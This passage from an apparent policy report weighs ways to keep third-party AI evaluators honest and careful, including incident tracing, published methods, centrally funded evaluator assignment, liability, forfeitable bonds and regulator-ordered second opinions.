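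Scoring an evaluator's predictions would cost little, but it works only for events that happen fairly often. If an evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, waiting to see whether it happens reveals little about whether the estimate was right. An evaluator could also improve its score by choosing easy questions, so an outside body should write them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods used to estimate risks in industries such as nuclear power assume that people can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for AI. An evaluator's predictions would also omit any danger that nobody had foreseen.

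### Tracing incidents back to an evaluation

After an accident or attack involving an AI model, investigators could look for the evaluation of that version and ask whether the evaluator should have found the problem. There are several possible answers:

- The evaluator tested for the hazard but did not detect it.
- It saw evidence of the hazard and accepted a weak explanation.
- It never tested for the hazard, although it could have.
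- The developer ruled out the test, or did not allow enough time or access.
- The developer changed the model or its safeguards afterwards.

The first three answers could count against the evaluator, although even a competent test sometimes fails. The other two point to the developer. Investigators could tell the five apart only with good enough records. Kalkar and colleagues would require a plan before testing starts, a record of every later change to it, and a statement of exactly which version and uses the finding covers. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion stops being valid, and review again after a serious incident or a major change.

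The main cost is keeping records and paying skilled investigators. The main weakness is that developers often learn about incidents first and, like Google, may decide not to announce them. The law would need to require developers to report incidents to someone else. Evaluators could also try to avoid blame by writing conclusions so narrow that almost any incident fell outside them.

### Publishing methods and access limits

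Publishing how an evaluator reached its conclusion lets other experts spot poor tests or faulty reasoning without waiting for an accident. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence a report deserves. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by it at the highest. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. A customer who saw "level 1" on a favourable report would know that much of it depended on the developer's honesty.

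Publishing an evaluation costs much less than repeating it, but full disclosure would let developers train models to pass the tests. The evaluator should therefore publish the design of its tests but keep the questions secret. An evaluator could also hide an important limitation among pages of routine ones. That would be harder in the public statement that Kalkar and colleagues want for each evaluation, which has required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Even a well-written report would not reveal that the evaluator had missed something if no reader thought of it either.

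### Letting someone else choose and pay the evaluator

All of these checks could support customers' right to replace the evaluator, because they give customers evidence to act on. They would be less necessary if the evaluator had little reason to please the developer. The Gujarat trial suggests that assigning evaluators and paying them from a central fund can help a great deal. The two Energy Star cases in which the programme chose the testing firm suggest the same, though on a very small scale.

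*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for each top company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. But the plan relies on the developers' agreement, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first money. The sums are also modest compared with the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in their own arrangement.

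In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed requiring companies to pay sliding-scale fees to a fund administrator, which would assign and pay licensed evaluators. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting test plans. The administrator would first check the quality of the plans and staff, then compare prices only among bids that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose one itself.

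Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work. They could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They could still earn a bonus for accuracy in seeded tests, provided that false alarms counted as errors.

The proposal needs a new law and several new organisations, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Every evaluator would also depend on one administrator for payment, so a group that annoyed the administrator could lose all its work instead of one client. An independent committee would oversee the assignments to reduce this risk, but in some subjects it would have very few evaluators to choose from.

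Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluations to cover everyday harms in schools, workplaces and public services. Those harms deserve attention, but evaluating them would require some of the same money and staff as evaluating catastrophic risks. The plan doesn't give customers a vote on the evaluator either, although their complaints could lead to a review of the evaluator's work.

### Making the evaluator pay for mistakes

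Liability would let people harmed by a missed hazard sue the evaluator. The laboratory experiment described earlier suggests that liability could help more than the freedom to switch evaluators. But an evaluator with a few million dollars could not pay for a disaster costing billions, and the victims would have to prove that its mistake contributed to the harm. Good evaluators might also avoid the most dangerous subjects for fear of lawsuits.

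Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This is better than the broad immunity in the federal discussion draft, because a careless evaluator would lose its protection.

Making developers liable may be more useful than making evaluators liable, because developers can pay far more. Koivula and Tlaie argue that clear liability would give developers a reason to invest in rigorous evaluations, and that insurers could offer lower premiums to those that did. But that incentive would be weaker if passing an evaluation protected the developer in court. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot programme already gives companies some "evidentiary support" in civil cases if they pass. If evaluators were also immune from liability, a lenient evaluation could reduce the developer's liability at no legal risk to the evaluator.

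A forfeitable bond avoids some of the difficulties of a lawsuit. The evaluator would deposit money with a trustee and lose it if an agreed failure came to light. For the bond alone to make carelessness unprofitable, it would have to be at least:

**c / (d(q − f))**

Here q is the yearly chance that a careless evaluator would lose the bond, and f is the yearly chance that a careful one would. If carelessness saves $200,000 a year, the bond must be about $3 million when half of the misses are discovered and $15 million when a tenth are. With the 20 seeded tests, about $310,000 would be enough.

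A bond therefore doesn't remove the need to find mistakes. It can deter carelessness even when the contract earns little profit, and customers don't have to find a new evaluator after every failure. But a large bond would exclude small nonprofits. Even METR would have to tie up about a fifth of its recent $71 million in commitments to provide $15 million. Evaluators with money at stake might also report "insufficient evidence" too often, so the contract should penalise unjustified refusals to reach a conclusion.

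### Ordering a second opinion

A regulator that doubted an evaluation could order a second one without dismissing the first evaluator. In the UK's "skilled person" reviews of financial firms, either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. For AI, the regulator should appoint the reviewer, because a developer could choose a lenient one to confirm a lenient evaluation.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a review panel whose members would be chosen by the fund administrator. The panel would examine disputed findings and could carry out extra assessments, with a scope and budget that someone independent had approved. A separate arbitration authority would make binding decisions on disputes about access. Any disagreement the panel did not resolve would stay on the record.

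The panel would draw on the same small group of experts who did the original evaluations. Its members might hesitate to criticise the work of colleagues who could later review theirs, or might be too harsh on a competitor. Including an expert from another field, such as a biologist who does not evaluate AI for a living, could help with both problems. The panel would also need time and access to the model, and the proposal does not give it the power to delay a release.

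A more serious problem is that a missed hazard may never cause a dispute. A developer whose model wrongly passes has no reason to complain, and the evaluator believes the model is safe. A panel that waited for objections would mostly hear from developers who thought an evaluator had been too strict. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this. It would set aside money for repeat evaluations, and the administrator would release the money when documented signs of risk appeared. But a missed hazard may produce no such signs, so the administrator should also send the panel a random selection of passes that nobody has questioned.
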